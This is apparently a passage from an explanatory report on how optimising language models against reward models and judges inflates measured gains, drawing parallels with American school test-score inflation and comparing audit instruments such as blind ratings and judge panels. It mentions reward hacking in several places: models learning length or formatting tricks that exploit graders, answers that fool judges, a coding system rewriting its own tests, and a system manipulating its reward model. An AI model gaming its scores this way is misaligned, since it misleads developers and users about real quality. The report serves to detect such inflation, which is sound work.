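Some evaluators combine several scores, and the reward model's score may be one of them. Training that raises the reward model's score then raises the combined score, even if none of the other scores improve. Suppose an index averages four graders' scores and a developer trains a system against one of the graders. If that grader's score rises by 8 points and the other three don't change, the index rises by 2 points, while the average of the other three correctly shows no gain.

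Test developers call this part-whole inflation. It occurs when they check whether a question agrees with a total score that includes that question. *Part-whole inflation*, a help page for the item-analysis program Lertap, describes it as a kind of contamination that is minimal in long tests but may be noticeable in tests of about 30 questions or fewer. A composite of four or five automatic metrics has far fewer components than that.

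The standard remedy is to correlate the part with the rest of the total. Shimizu (2011), in *Item Analysis Using the Correlations between Items and Latent Variable*, traces the usual formula to Guilford in 1953:

corrected r = (r × S_t − S_j) / √(S_t² + S_j² − 2 × r × S_t × S_j)

Here r is the correlation between the part and the total, and S_j and S_t are their standard deviations. Suppose the reward model's score has a standard deviation of 1, the sum of all four graders' scores has a standard deviation of 2.5, and the two correlate .70. The numerator is 0.75 and the denominator about 1.94, so the corrected correlation is .39. If the four graders had nothing in common and each had a standard deviation of 1, each would still correlate .50 with their sum, and the formula would correctly give zero. Anyone with the raw scores can leave the part out and recalculate, so the formula is more useful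 to a reader of a published evaluation, who may have only the summary statistics.

Shimizu objects that leaving out a different question each time means comparing each question with a different total. Similarly, if three companies each train against a different grader in the index, removing only that grader from each company's result would score the companies on different measures. A fair comparison would remove all three graders from every company's result, which might leave too few graders for a useful index.

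Removing the reward model's score from a composite measure leaves any error the score shares with the other components, so the earlier formula for c still applies to what remains. Some composite quality measures for speech enhancement, which cleans up noisy recordings, include PESQ, an automatic metric that developers also train on.

### The winner's score

Best-of-N adds another source of inflation when the evaluator reuses the scores that picked the winner. A language-model judge often gives the same answer somewhat different scores on different runs. If 16 equally good answers differ in score only because of this noise, and the noise is normal, the highest score will average about 1.77 standard deviations above the answers' common mean. The excess is 0.56 standard deviations for 2 answers, 1.03 for 4 and 2.51 for 100. On a 10-point scale where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5,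 picking the highest-scoring of 16 equally good answers would appear to improve quality by almost 0.9 points.

Testing on more prompts doesn't reduce this inflation, because on every prompt the judge selects a response whose score is too high by chance. Choosing between checkpoints inflates scores much less, because each checkpoint's score is an average over many questions and most of the noise cancels. If individual grades have a standard deviation of 20 points out of 100, the average over 600 questions has a standard error of about 0.8, and the best of 12 equally good checkpoints would look at most about 1.3 points better than it is. The home-insurance company in the earlier example avoided even this by choosing its checkpoint on separate questions.

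Scoring the winner again and discarding its first score removes the excess. *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) proves that one fresh score is enough for an unbiased estimate of the judge's average score for the winner. It also gives an unbiased estimator for developers who have only a fixed set of repeated scores. The proof assumes that repeated scores are independent. If the judge returns an identical score every time, scoring the winner again adds no information.

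Scoring the selected answers again with the same judge also doesn't remove the judge's consistent errors. In the worked example, the reward model's error variance is 0.5. Suppose 0.3 of that comes from fixed biases, such as a bias toward long answers, and 0.2 from noise that changes between runs. The fresh scores are then equivalent to those of the example's evaluator M with c = 0.3. The measured gain is 1.5 with the reused scores and 1.3 with the fresh scores, while the true gain is 1.0.

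### Where the model breaks down

Goodhart's law holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several forms of this. In regressional Goodhart, the metric equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high metric also selects for noise. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable with any inexact metric. The model above is regressional Goodhart with a second instrument added. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional Goodhart the easiest form to beat because the expected shortfall is predictable. Kelley's formula, for instance, gives the size of the correction.

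In extremal Goodhart, optimisation moves the system into a region where the old relationship between metric and goal no longer holds. Sometimes the metric was only ever an approximation. A reward model trained on answers of 100 to 300 words may learn that longer is better, which was roughly true of those answers, and keep rewarding length at 900 words. In other cases, the relationship itself changes. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between the two variants to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate. Covariances measured on the baseline system's answers can't predict it, because that system rarely produces answers in the new region.

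The assumption that T and E_R are independent can also fail. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), the paper behind the gold-reward-model experiment, gives an example of what Manheim and Garrabrant call causal Goodhart. Informative answers tend to be good and long, so a reward model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Training then produces longer answers that aren't more informative. Gao, Schulman and Hilton expected this to look much like regressional Goodhart in their data. They set aside adversarial Goodhart, in which the system manipulates the reward model, because their models weren't capable of it, and warned that their results might not extend to systems that were.

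The baseline covariances can go out of date even if the instruments work as before. Verhelst points out that an entrance test with a reliability of .85 among a university's applicants will be less reliable among its students, because the students differ less from one another. Something similar may happen as training makes a system's answers more uniform. If Var(T) fell from 1 to 0.4 while c stayed at 0.3, the unreal share of any further gain would rise from 23% to 43%.

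Rare, large errors inflate measured gain more than the formula predicts. Suppose that a reward model's scores equal true quality, with a variance of 1, except that one answer in every 1,000 contains odd formatting that earns it 10 undeserved points. These answers are otherwise of ordinary quality, and the evaluator has the same flaw. The flaw adds only 0.1 to the variance of the scores, so the formula predicts an unreal share of 9%. The table shows what would happen under best-of-N selection.

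| N | Rise in true quality | Rise in the evaluator's score | Unreal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.74 | 1.90 | 8% |
| 100 | 2.27 | 3.22 | 30% |
| 1,000 | 1.37 | 7.69 | 82% |

The prediction is accurate at N = 16, when a flawed answer wins on fewer than 2% of prompts. At N = 1,000, a flawed answer wins on 63% of prompts, and users get worse answers than at N = 16, even though the evaluator shows by far its largest gain.

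The flaw in that example has a fixed size, but theorists have also studied heavy-tailed errors, where extreme values are rare but much more common than in a normal distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed errors produce only a weak Goodhart effect. When the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than true quality has, higher scores go with lower quality among the highest-scoring outputs. A very large sum of two heavy-tailed quantities usually comes from one extreme value, which here is more likely to be the error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that, with heavy-tailed errors, optimisation can eventually return true quality to its baseline, and that a KL penalty doesn't reliably prevent this. With lighter-tailed errors, true quality can keep rising without limit.

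The model also assumes that all the instruments measure the same T, but in practice they may weight its parts differently. Suppose accuracy and tone are unrelated, vary equally and both count towards the reward model's and the evaluator's scores, while the audit comes from experts who grade accuracy alone. Cov(R, H) is then half of Cov(R, M), even if the reward model and evaluator share no error, and the formula classes half of the gain as unreal. That half came from tone, and it is inflation only if the developer doesn't count tone as part of quality, which can't be determined from the covariances. Campbell and Fiske made the same point about tests, observing that one tester's unwanted response habit may be the trait that another wants to measure. A difference in scale can cause a similar error. If the experts use only half of the range that the evaluator uses, their covariance with R halves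 for that reason alone.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, compared the regressional model with experimental results. They assumed, as above, that a reward model's score is true quality plus independent normal noise, and derived the same result for the reward model's own gain: the real part is Var(T)/Var(R). They then related this to accuracy, the percentage of answer pairs that the reward model ranks correctly, which is the figure that developers usually publish. They solved the relationship numerically, but it also has a simple closed form:

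real share of the reward model's gain = sin²(π × (accuracy − ½))

By this formula, the real share of the gain is 35% for a reward model with 70% accuracy, 65% at 80% accuracy, and 90% at 90% accuracy. The reward model in the worked example would have an accuracy of about 80%.

To see whether reward models behave this way, Wen and colleagues trained ten of them from Llama 3 8B, each on preference data with a different proportion of the labels reversed. Each model in turn served as the gold reward model while the other nine served as imperfect copies, which gave 90 pairs. They then optimised against the copies, using reinforcement learning and best-of-N with up to 1,280 answers to each of 2,733 prompts. A copy's accuracy helped predict how much the gold score improved, with a rank correlation of .75 for best-of-N and .61 for reinforcement learning.

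However, some pairs fell well away from the predicted curve, and reward models with similar accuracy over-optimised quite differently. The gold score hardly fell with one gold model, even under heavy best-of-N selection, but fell noticeably with another for nearly all of the copies. Wen and colleagues suspect that other forms of Goodhart's law affected the second case. Their reward models all came from the same base model and the same set of answer pairs, and differed mainly in randomly reversed labels. Those reversals are close to the independent noise that the formula assumes, so the formula probably won't fit any better for a commercial judge and real users.

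How well accuracy predicted the results also depended on which answers were compared. The most informative test pairs matched a middling answer with a poor one for best-of-N, but a very good answer with a middling one for reinforcement learning, probably because reinforcement learning pushed the system further towards answers that the gold model ranked highly. A developer who wants to use the third-measure formula before a long training run should therefore estimate the covariances on the best answers the baseline system can produce, as well as on its typical ones.

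## What school testing found when scores became targets

Covariances measured before training can't show what happens once people start working to raise the score. American schools have decades of experience with such efforts. During the 1980s, many states and school districts began judging teachers and schools by tests they had previously used to monitor students. Scores often rose within a few years, and researchers had to find out how much of the rise reflected learning.

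John Jacob Cannell, a physician in West Virginia, gave an early warning in 1987. As Phelps (2010) recounts in *The Source of Lake Wobegon*, Cannell wondered why his state's students kept scoring above the national average on commercial tests when they did poorly on other measures. He surveyed the other states, and every one reported above-average scores in its elementary schools. Journalists and researchers called this the Lake Wobegon effect, after a fictional radio-comedy town where all the children are above average. Possible causes included outdated national averages, teaching to the test and cheating.

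### A test is a sample

A mathematics test might use 40 questions to sample a much larger body of knowledge, called the domain. Scores are a good estimate of how well students know the domain when nobody prepares specifically for the test, because students who are good at the tested topics tend to be good at the others too. The estimate becomes less accurate once teachers concentrate on the tested topics.

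Suppose a domain has ten equally important topics, and the test covers four of them. Students improve by 10 points on each tested topic but slip by 2 points on each of the other six, because teachers spend less time on those. The test score rises by 10 points, but average mastery of the domain rises by only (4 × 10 − 6 × 2) / 10 = 2.8 points. The other 7.2 points, or 72% of the gain, are inflation, even though nobody cheated and the students did learn the four topics.

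An audit test is a second test of the same domain that teachers have little reason to prepare for. It will show a gain of about 2.8 points if it draws on all ten topics, but a gain of 10 if it covers the same four topics in the same style, which would hide the problem. Real learning should show up on any good test of the domain, so researchers treat a gain that appears on only one test as a sign of score inflation.

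American researchers have mostly used the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) as their audit. It is a federal programme that tests samples of students across the country, gives each student only some of the questions, and publishes no results for individual schools. A handbook chapter, *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* (2026), describes NAEP as low-stakes but not no-stakes, and officials cite its results when they defend their policies.

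Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, set out the logic more formally. They describe a test as a collection of performance elements, a deliberately vague term for anything that affects either the score or the conclusions people draw from it. Each element has a test weight, which is how much the score changes when performance on that element changes slightly:

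test weight of element i = ∂(score) / ∂(performance on i)

Each element also has an inference weight, which is its importance to the people who use the score. Nobody can specify these weights exactly, but a score is a good guide to achievement only if performance under the test weights predicts performance on the domain under the inference weights. Topics that matter but never appear on the test have a test weight of zero. Skill at eliminating wrong answers to multiple-choice questions has a positive test weight and, for most purposes, an inference weight of zero.

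### A district that changed tests

*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) examines a large, poor urban school district that had switched from one commercial multiple-choice test to another. The district used the old test, which the researchers call Test C, until 1986 and the new one, Test B, from 1987. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C to 840 third-graders in 36 schools.

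The table shows the result for the median school in grade equivalents. A score of 3.7 is average for a third-grader in spring, and 0.1 is one month of the school year.

| Test and year | Mathematics | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Test C, 1986 (its last year as the district's test) | 4.25 | 3.8 |
| Test B, 1987 (its first year) | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Test B, 1990 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| Test C, 1990 (given by the researchers) | 3.83 | 3.4 |

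The district's published mathematics scores dropped when the test changed and then recovered by six months. But on the old test, students in 1990 scored about four months lower than students in 1986. Part of the 1987 drop came from Test B's scale, which was based on newer and tougher national averages. When the researchers put the 1990 Test C results on a scale about as old as Test B's, the median school scored 3.7 in mathematics, six months below its result on Test B.

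The gap was much larger in some schools. One scored more than three years lower on Test C than on Test B, and five of the 36 schools scored at least a year lower. About 750 students took both tests in 1990, so differences between groups of students cannot explain the gap in their scores. In mathematics, their median score was at the 67th percentile nationally on Test B and the 51st on Test C.

In reading, by contrast, the median school had gained only one month on Test B since 1987, and its 1990 scores on the two tests were almost the same after the researchers adjusted the scale. That fits the inflation account, since there was little gain that could have been inflated, though the average score across schools was still about three months higher on Test B.

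Nobody in the district took Test C in 1987, so the study can't show what share of the six-month rise in mathematics was real. It shows only how far apart scores on the two tests were by 1990. The 1986 score was probably inflated too, because teachers were then preparing students for Test C.

### Kentucky, Texas and other states

Kentucky reported large gains soon after it introduced a new state test, KIRIS. For *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) asked teachers why scores had initially risen in their schools. The teachers credited test preparation and familiarity with the test much more than improved knowledge or skills.

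Koretz and Barron examined Kentucky's score gains in RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (1998). Koretz and Béguin cite the study among those showing that inflation can be very large, and they describe one of its checks, which needed no second test. Kentucky reused some questions, so Koretz and Barron could compare students' results on those with their results on new ones. In three of four comparisons in mathematics, new questions were somewhat harder relative to reused ones in the schools with the biggest gains. There was no such pattern in reading. The check probably understates inflation, because the new questions resembled the reused ones, and preparing for the reused ones would also have helped students with the new ones.

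The most prominent case was Texas, where gains on the state test, TAAS, were so large that people called them the Texas miracle. Students had to pass TAAS to graduate from high school, and the scores affected teachers' and principals' evaluations and sometimes their pay. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared the gains with those on NAEP, dividing each gain by the standard deviation of the scores to put the two tests on a common scale.

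Between 1994 and 1998, white fourth-graders in Texas gained .31 standard deviations in reading on TAAS and .13 on NAEP, so only about two fifths of their TAAS gain also appeared on NAEP. Black and Hispanic students gained more on TAAS, up to .49, while students of colour as a whole gained .15 on NAEP. The national NAEP average rose by similar amounts, so Texas's policies may have contributed little even to the state's NAEP gains.

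The result for fourth-grade mathematics was more favourable. The NAEP gains ranged from .25 to .43 for the various groups, clearly larger than the national gains. The TAAS gains were larger still, so inflation and real improvement can evidently occur together. The mathematics comparison is rougher than the one for reading, because the NAEP figures cover 1992 to 1996 and the TAAS figures cover 1994 to 1998.

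In 1998 the score gap between white and black students was also about half as large on TAAS as on NAEP, and it had been shrinking on TAAS while growing slightly on NAEP. Klein and colleagues suspect that schools with many poor and minority students spent more time preparing for TAAS. But some strong students had also reached the top of the TAAS scale, which would narrow the gap even without special preparation.

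In a separate study, Klein and colleagues gave other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools a few weeks after TAAS. The table shows some of the correlations, first across students and then across school averages.

| Pair of tests | Students | Schools |
|---|---|---|
| TAAS mathematics and TAAS reading | .81 | .85 |
| TAAS mathematics and Stanford 9 mathematics | .46 | .02 |
| Stanford 9 mathematics and Stanford 9 science | .55 | .78 |

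Two subjects measured by the same programme correlate far more strongly than one subject measured by two programmes, which is the pattern that worried Campbell and Fiske. Averaging over schools, as the last row does, normally raises correlations, but the correlation between the two mathematics tests vanished. That would make sense if schools differed mainly in how hard they prepared for TAAS. However, 20 schools from one part of the state are weak evidence about Texas as a whole, and Klein and colleagues were reluctant to generalise from them. TAAS scores in these schools also had almost no relation to poverty, whereas *RAND versus RAND*, Education Next's critical review of the study, points out that the usual strong relation appears across all Texas schools.

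Jacob (2007), in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, found considerable inflation of state test scores relative to NAEP in several states, including states with quite different testing systems. He then looked at individual questions in Texas to see how the state test, TAAS, differed from NAEP. NAEP includes open-ended questions and lets students use calculators or rulers on some others, but neither difference explained why TAAS scores had risen faster. Differences in skills and format between the tests did explain the faster rise for fourth-graders, but not for eighth-graders.

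The fourth-grade result could mean that Texas taught the skills in its curriculum well and NAEP gave them too little weight. It could also mean that teachers dropped other skills because TAAS didn't test them, even though Texans care about those skills too. Analyzing the questions can show where in a test a gain occurred, but deciding whether the gain is inflated also requires a view of what students ought to be learning.

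### How scores rise without learning to match

Koretz and Béguin divide the ways of inflating a score into reallocation, coaching and cheating. Something similar to each can happen in language model training, though some parallels are looser than they first appear.

Reallocation means moving teaching time towards what the test covers. A school may take time from science and give it to mathematics, which can actually improve students' mathematics. The mathematics score is then accurate, and the harm is that students learn less science. This has no exact counterpart in model training. A model may get worse at one task while learning another, but this happens because training changes parameters that both tasks use, not because the tasks compete for a fixed amount of time.

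Reallocation within a subject inflates the score because students really improve on the tested topics, but the total no longer represents the subject. One teacher in a Vermont study that Koretz and Béguin cite said of scoring guides, "What's in the rubrics gets done, and what isn't doesn't." The medical model in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which gained on checklists and lost on physicians' criteria, is a close match, and an exact one to the extent that it really improved on the checklist items and wasn't just exploiting the grader.

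Coaching means teaching details of the test that don't matter to anyone who uses the score. Koretz and Béguin found examples in a commercial guide to the Massachusetts state test. Questions on Pythagoras's theorem usually have whole-number answers, so the guide told students to memorise the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13. A student who does so gets the marks without being able to use the theorem on any other triangle. Coaching is worse than reallocation in that it makes even the score for the individual topic misleading.

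A system that learns to write longer answers because its reward model overrates length has been coached in this sense, since length has a positive test weight and an inference weight of zero. Learning to put answers in the format that an automatic checker expects is also coaching, unless users need that format too.

Cheating includes showing students the questions in advance and changing their answers. *Test-score inflation can boost graduation rates but comes with consequences* (Andrews, 2016) describes an analysis of New York's high school exit exams, which found that graders had raised the scores of 40 percent of the students who had fallen just short of passing. Likewise, if a coding system rewrites the tests meant to check its program, its score no longer depends on its work. Showing students the questions in advance corresponds to test questions leaking into training data.

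### Alignment, effort and cheating

Critics have offered other explanations for the gap between high-stakes tests and audits. Education Next argues that TAAS followed the Texas curriculum and NAEP did not, so good teaching would raise TAAS scores faster even if nobody taught to the test.

This is a reasonable objection to the Texas comparison, and Jacob's finding for fourth-graders gives it some support. But a close match between test and curriculum doesn't prevent inflation, as Koretz (2005) argues in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores*. Examiners could test a topic in the curriculum in dozens of ways, but the actual test may use the same two or three every year. Teachers can then narrow their lessons to those few without leaving the curriculum.

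The 1991 district study answers this more directly. The researchers wrote another test that matched the content of Test B and the district's curriculum but used different kinds of questions, including open-ended ones. Because such questions are harder, they first put the new test on Test B's scale using students in two other districts, one with low-stakes testing and one with high-stakes testing that didn't use Test B. Even after this adjustment, students in the original district scored seven months lower on the new test than on Test B in mathematics and three months lower in reading. Alignment can't easily explain this gap, since both tests covered the same curriculum.

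A federal advisory panel took the alignment argument much further when it considered how to use NAEP to check state results under the No Child Left Behind Act. It concluded that any growth on NAEP should be enough to confirm growth on a state test, since the tests differ in format and difficulty. By that rule, the NAEP gain of .13 in Texas would confirm the TAAS gain of .31. Koretz and Béguin reply that the panel confused the test with what it is meant to measure. Parents who want to know whether children can do mathematics rarely care about the format of the questions, so a gain that depends on the format is mostly not the kind they want to know about.

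Another possible explanation is that students don't try very hard on a test that doesn't count, which would make any audit look like evidence of inflation. Klein and colleagues point out that steady low effort cancels out when researchers compare gains, because it lowers the first score as much as the second. Koretz and Béguin are more cautious and regard motivation as a smaller problem for trends, but still a potential one. It would become serious if students tried less on the audit each year.

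Koretz and colleagues planned a check in 1991 for whether students tried less hard on the researchers' tests. A few weeks after the district's own testing, they gave about 135 students a parallel form of Test B, with the same design but different questions. If students had made little effort on the researchers' tests, they should have done worse on this one, but the median scores on the two versions were within one month, or two percentile points, of each other in every subject. Practice from having just taken Test B may have hidden a small loss of effort, and these students were better at mathematics than the district as a whole. But low effort also doesn't explain why the students who took both Test B and Test C scored seven months lower on Test C in mathematics and no lower in reading.

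The parallel form is also relevant to cheating, which Phelps considers the real cause of inflation. If students had seen the questions in advance, or teachers had corrected their answers, scores should have dropped on questions that nobody in the district had seen, but they didn't. The district's gains carried over to new questions of the same type but not to other tests, which is what coaching and reallocation would produce.

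Phelps fairly complains, however, that nobody else can check the study's results, because the researchers promised to keep the district and its tests anonymous. Few districts would take part on any other terms, and one of the main sites withdrew weeks before testing because of the political risk.

Phelps's own evidence comes from Cannell's survey. All but one of the tests in Cannell's reports were low-stakes by the modern definition, because they had no direct consequences for students, teachers or schools. Their scores were inflated anyway. He blames administrators who ran the tests themselves with little supervision. Phelps measured inflation as how many percentage points a state's results were above the 50th percentile, adjusted for its NAEP results. The average was 10.6 points in states with lax security, 9.7 with moderate security and 8.9 with tight security.

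These figures differ in the direction Phelps expects, but by less than two points, and they cover only 23 states. On the same measure, states with high-stakes testing averaged 11.4 points and the others 8.2, a larger difference that suggests stakes are a cause. Phelps notes that this difference isn't statistically significant and calls his measure rough. The survey is too small to settle the question.

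He also argues that coaching barely works. A review of 21 studies of preparation for the SAT, the American college entrance test, found average gains of 0.09 standard deviations on the verbal section and 0.16 on mathematics. But commercial courses are short, while a school can teach to a test for years. Those gains are also not negligible compared with the Texas results, where the whole NAEP gain in fourth-grade reading was 0.13 to 0.15.

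In a later article in Nonpartisan Education Review, Phelps agrees that score inflation is real, so the remaining dispute is about its causes. Comparing TAAS with NAEP can't settle it, because Texas teachers gave TAAS to their own students, and both coaching and cheating would produce TAAS gains that NAEP scores didn't match. The cause matters for the remedy, since better security would stop cheating but not coaching.

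### Audit items inside the test

A separate audit test has practical drawbacks even when its results are sound. NAEP covers only three grades, doesn't run every year and uses a different scale from the state tests. Koretz and Béguin therefore propose self-monitoring assessments, in which the high-stakes test itself contains some audit questions. Students answer both kinds of question in the same sitting, so differences in motivation should mostly disappear.

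Some audit questions would cover content that the rest of the test neglects, and others would present content it already covers in a different style. For example, if a state's test always shows graphs of upward-sloping lines, the audit questions could use downward-sloping ones. Students who understand the topic should be able to answer both, but students drilled on the usual version may not. A growing gap between scores on the usual questions and the audit questions would suggest score inflation.

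The main difficulty with audit questions is deciding when to add them. If they are included from the first year, test developers can measure how hard they are before anyone has had a chance to prepare. But the developers won't yet know which patterns teachers will notice and exploit, so they may audit the wrong things. Teachers may also spot the audit questions and start preparing students for them.

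Adding audit questions later lets developers target the shortcuts teachers use, but it leaves them without a baseline. Testing programmes compare one year with the next by repeating some questions, known as linking items. If coaching has made the linking items easier, the usual calculations count the improvement as learning and build it into the scale. When students then do badly on the new audit questions, nobody can tell how much of the gap is inflation and how much is because those questions are harder. Developers can still compare schools, as Koretz and Barron did in Kentucky, to see whether the gap is wider where scores rose fastest.

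One way to recover the baseline is to give both sets of questions to students in another state who haven't prepared for the test. That requires schools there to give extra tests for someone else's benefit. It also assumes that the difference in difficulty between the two sets is the same for students who follow a different curriculum.

Koretz, Jennings and colleagues reported the first three trials in *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (2016). They used mathematics tests in three grades and chose a setting where other studies had already documented inflation, to see whether the audit questions would detect it. The questions behaved as expected in many cases, even though the trials had what the researchers call severe conservative biases, which made inflation harder to detect. The results are encouraging, but detecting known inflation is easier than measuring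 it accurately in a new setting.

The trials were part of a larger Harvard project that also studied test data from New York, Texas and Massachusetts. The whole project received $1,564,713 over five years, according to the Institute of Education Sciences' *Developing More Effective Test-Based Accountability by Improving Validity Under High-Stakes Conditions* (2011). New York's state education department provided the opportunity to try out the new designs.

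Incentives may be a bigger obstacle than money. Everyone in a school system, from teachers to state officials, benefits from larger reported gains, and an audit can only leave those gains as they are or reduce them. Koretz and Béguin concluded that self-monitoring tests would need either a policy change or an independent body with no stake in the scores. In a 2020 blog post quoted by Nonpartisan Education Review, Koretz wrote that there had been only a few serious efforts to redesign tests to resist score inflation.

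### What carries over to language models

A language model is much easier to audit than a school. Nobody could bring back the third-graders of 1987 to take Test C, but a developer who has kept the baseline system can still give it any new test. This solves the problem with late audit questions. The developer can first study which shortcuts the optimised system has learned, then write questions that those shortcuts don't help with and give them to both systems. The baseline system's results show how hard the new questions are for the system as it was before the optimisation.

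Comparing models also avoids several other complications of school research. A model whose parameters are fixed doesn't learn from taking a test, so practice on one version can't raise its score on the next. Both systems can answer the same questions, whereas the Texas study had to compare one year's fourth-graders with those of four years later. Even the NAEP gains in that study may be slightly too high, because Texas had begun to exclude more students with disabilities from the test.

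The size of the inflation is much less likely to carry over to reinforcement learning. Teachers typically see state test results once a year and have to guess which recurring features of the test are worth teaching to. In reinforcement learning, every answer gets a score, and training can reinforce patterns that no person would notice. Many teachers also want their students to learn mathematics and will skip tricks that only help with the test. Training has no equivalent restraint, since even the KL penalty doesn't distinguish real improvements from tricks. The school studies therefore show that inflation can make up more than half of a gain under fairly weak pressure, but they don't establish an upper limit for a system trained towards a score over thousands of steps.

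## Choosing an audit instrument and keeping it independent

An audit instrument that shares the reward model's errors makes false gains look real, as the parallel form of Test B did in the 1991 district study. One that is too noisy or covers too little of true quality misses real gains. School researchers mostly had to use whatever second test they could get, but developers of language models can choose among several instruments. The best choice isn't always the instrument that agrees most with people on ordinary answers.

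### Five kinds of instrument

| Instrument | Independence from the reward model | Coverage of true quality | Noise | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind human ratings | Good, unless the reward model learned from similar raters | Broad, but people miss errors they can't check | High | High |
| Outcomes that a program can check | Very good, unless training rewarded the same outcomes | Narrow | Low | Low once the checks exist |
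| Judge of another lineage | Uncertain without testing | Broad | Moderate | Low |
| Panel of judges | About the average of its members | Broad | Lower than one judge's | Low to moderate |
| Audit items that vary incidental features | Good for the features they vary | Only those features | Depends on the scoring | Mostly the work of writing them |

Blind human ratings are the best choice for important decisions, such as whether to release a system, and for checking the other instruments. "Blind" means raters don't know which system wrote an answer or how any other instrument scored it. But raters aren't necessarily independent of the reward model, especially if it learned from similar raters, as probably happened with the flattering GPT-4o update. Specialists with time to check facts are safer, even if the budget then covers only a few hundred answers.

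The quality of the ratings also depends on the instructions behind them. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers validate language-model judges against human judgments whose own quality is doubtful. One example is SummEval, a benchmark of summaries that people rated from 1 to 5. Three later studies of language-model judges used it with scales ranging from 1–3 to 1–100, and only one kept the original definition of fluency. When a judge and the human raters follow different instructions, a correlation between their scores is weak evidence that the judge measures what the people rated.

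Outcomes that a program can check, such as a correct final answer or code that runs, are the obvious choice where they cover most of what users want. Where they cover less, they can still show that training improved something. In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 32-billion-parameter model, with a larger model, Qwen3-235B, grading its answers against rubrics. The trained model's score rose from 64.5 to 68.8 on MuSR, a story-reasoning test that needs no judge, but fell from 84.0 to 82.3 on an automatic check of formatting instructions. Neither test measures the quality of the model's legal arguments, which a language-model judge scored 8.9 points higher after training.

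A judge from another model family suits routine measurement over thousands of answers, because it can assess the whole task and costs very little. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, paid 29 cents for 2,100 calls to Claude Haiku 5.5. But it is hard to know how independent such a judge is. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that answers that exploit one judge also partly fool a judge from another family, and that how much they do so depends on the judge used in training.

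A judge can be kept out of training and still not be independent. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* reserved GPT-OSS-120B for evaluation, but that model is related to GPT-OSS-20B, one of the training judges. It was also one of three models whose majority vote defined the correct verdicts used to measure the training judges' accuracy. The study's design limits the damage, because its main comparisons vary how a judge gives its verdicts and keep the judge itself fixed. Any preference GPT-OSS-120B has for its own model family should therefore favour both systems about equally.

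Audit items work like the extra questions in a self-monitoring school test. The home-insurance company from the earlier example could use them to check whether its assistant mentions the excess too often and neglects deadlines. It would write 200 questions to which the excess is irrelevant and 200 in which a deadline is about to pass, then give all of them to both the baseline and the optimised assistant. Audit items are the right choice when a developer already suspects a particular shortcut, but they can't reveal one that nobody has thought of.

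### What a panel of judges adds

Averaging several judges seems an easy way to get a more trustworthy audit, but it helps only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven families. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. There were 1,000 items, and for each one Kohli took the majority label of 100 people as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was .39. A formula from survey sampling converts k judges with an average error correlation of ρ into an effective number of independent judges:

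effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

For the nine judges, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise the number above 1/ρ, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items; if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On two similar datasets the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, although a developer would need trusted labels to know which judge was best. Choosing one judge per family didn't help, and the three most strongly correlated pairs all came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to .46. By the same formula, ten human annotators were equivalent to between four and six independent ones, but that estimate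 treats the annotators as interchangeable.

Newer judges are more accurate but not more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 the same 400 pairs of answers, with the better answer in each pair already known. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of .56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Five small open-weight judges were right only 66% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of .20. Between a frontier judge and an open-weight judge, the correlation was .07. Adding the five open-weight judges to six frontier judges raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the accuracy of the majority vote rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, which was below the 93.3% that GPT, Claude and Grok reached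 as a group of three.

*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shopping, reports better results with a panel. Its 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but together they outperformed every individual judge. Errors correlated at .53 within a model family and .34 across families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

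The effective number measures how much the judges share one another's errors, but an audit depends on how much they share the reward model's errors. Averaging doesn't reduce that overlap, because in the earlier statistical model the covariance between the reward model's error and a panel's average error is the average of the members' covariances. Suppose three judges' errors have covariances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 with the reward model's error, and the other values match the worked example, in which true quality rises by 1.0. The measured gains would be 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 for the individual judges and 1.2 for the panel, however many prompts the developer used. Anyone who knew which judge was the most independent would do better to use it alone.

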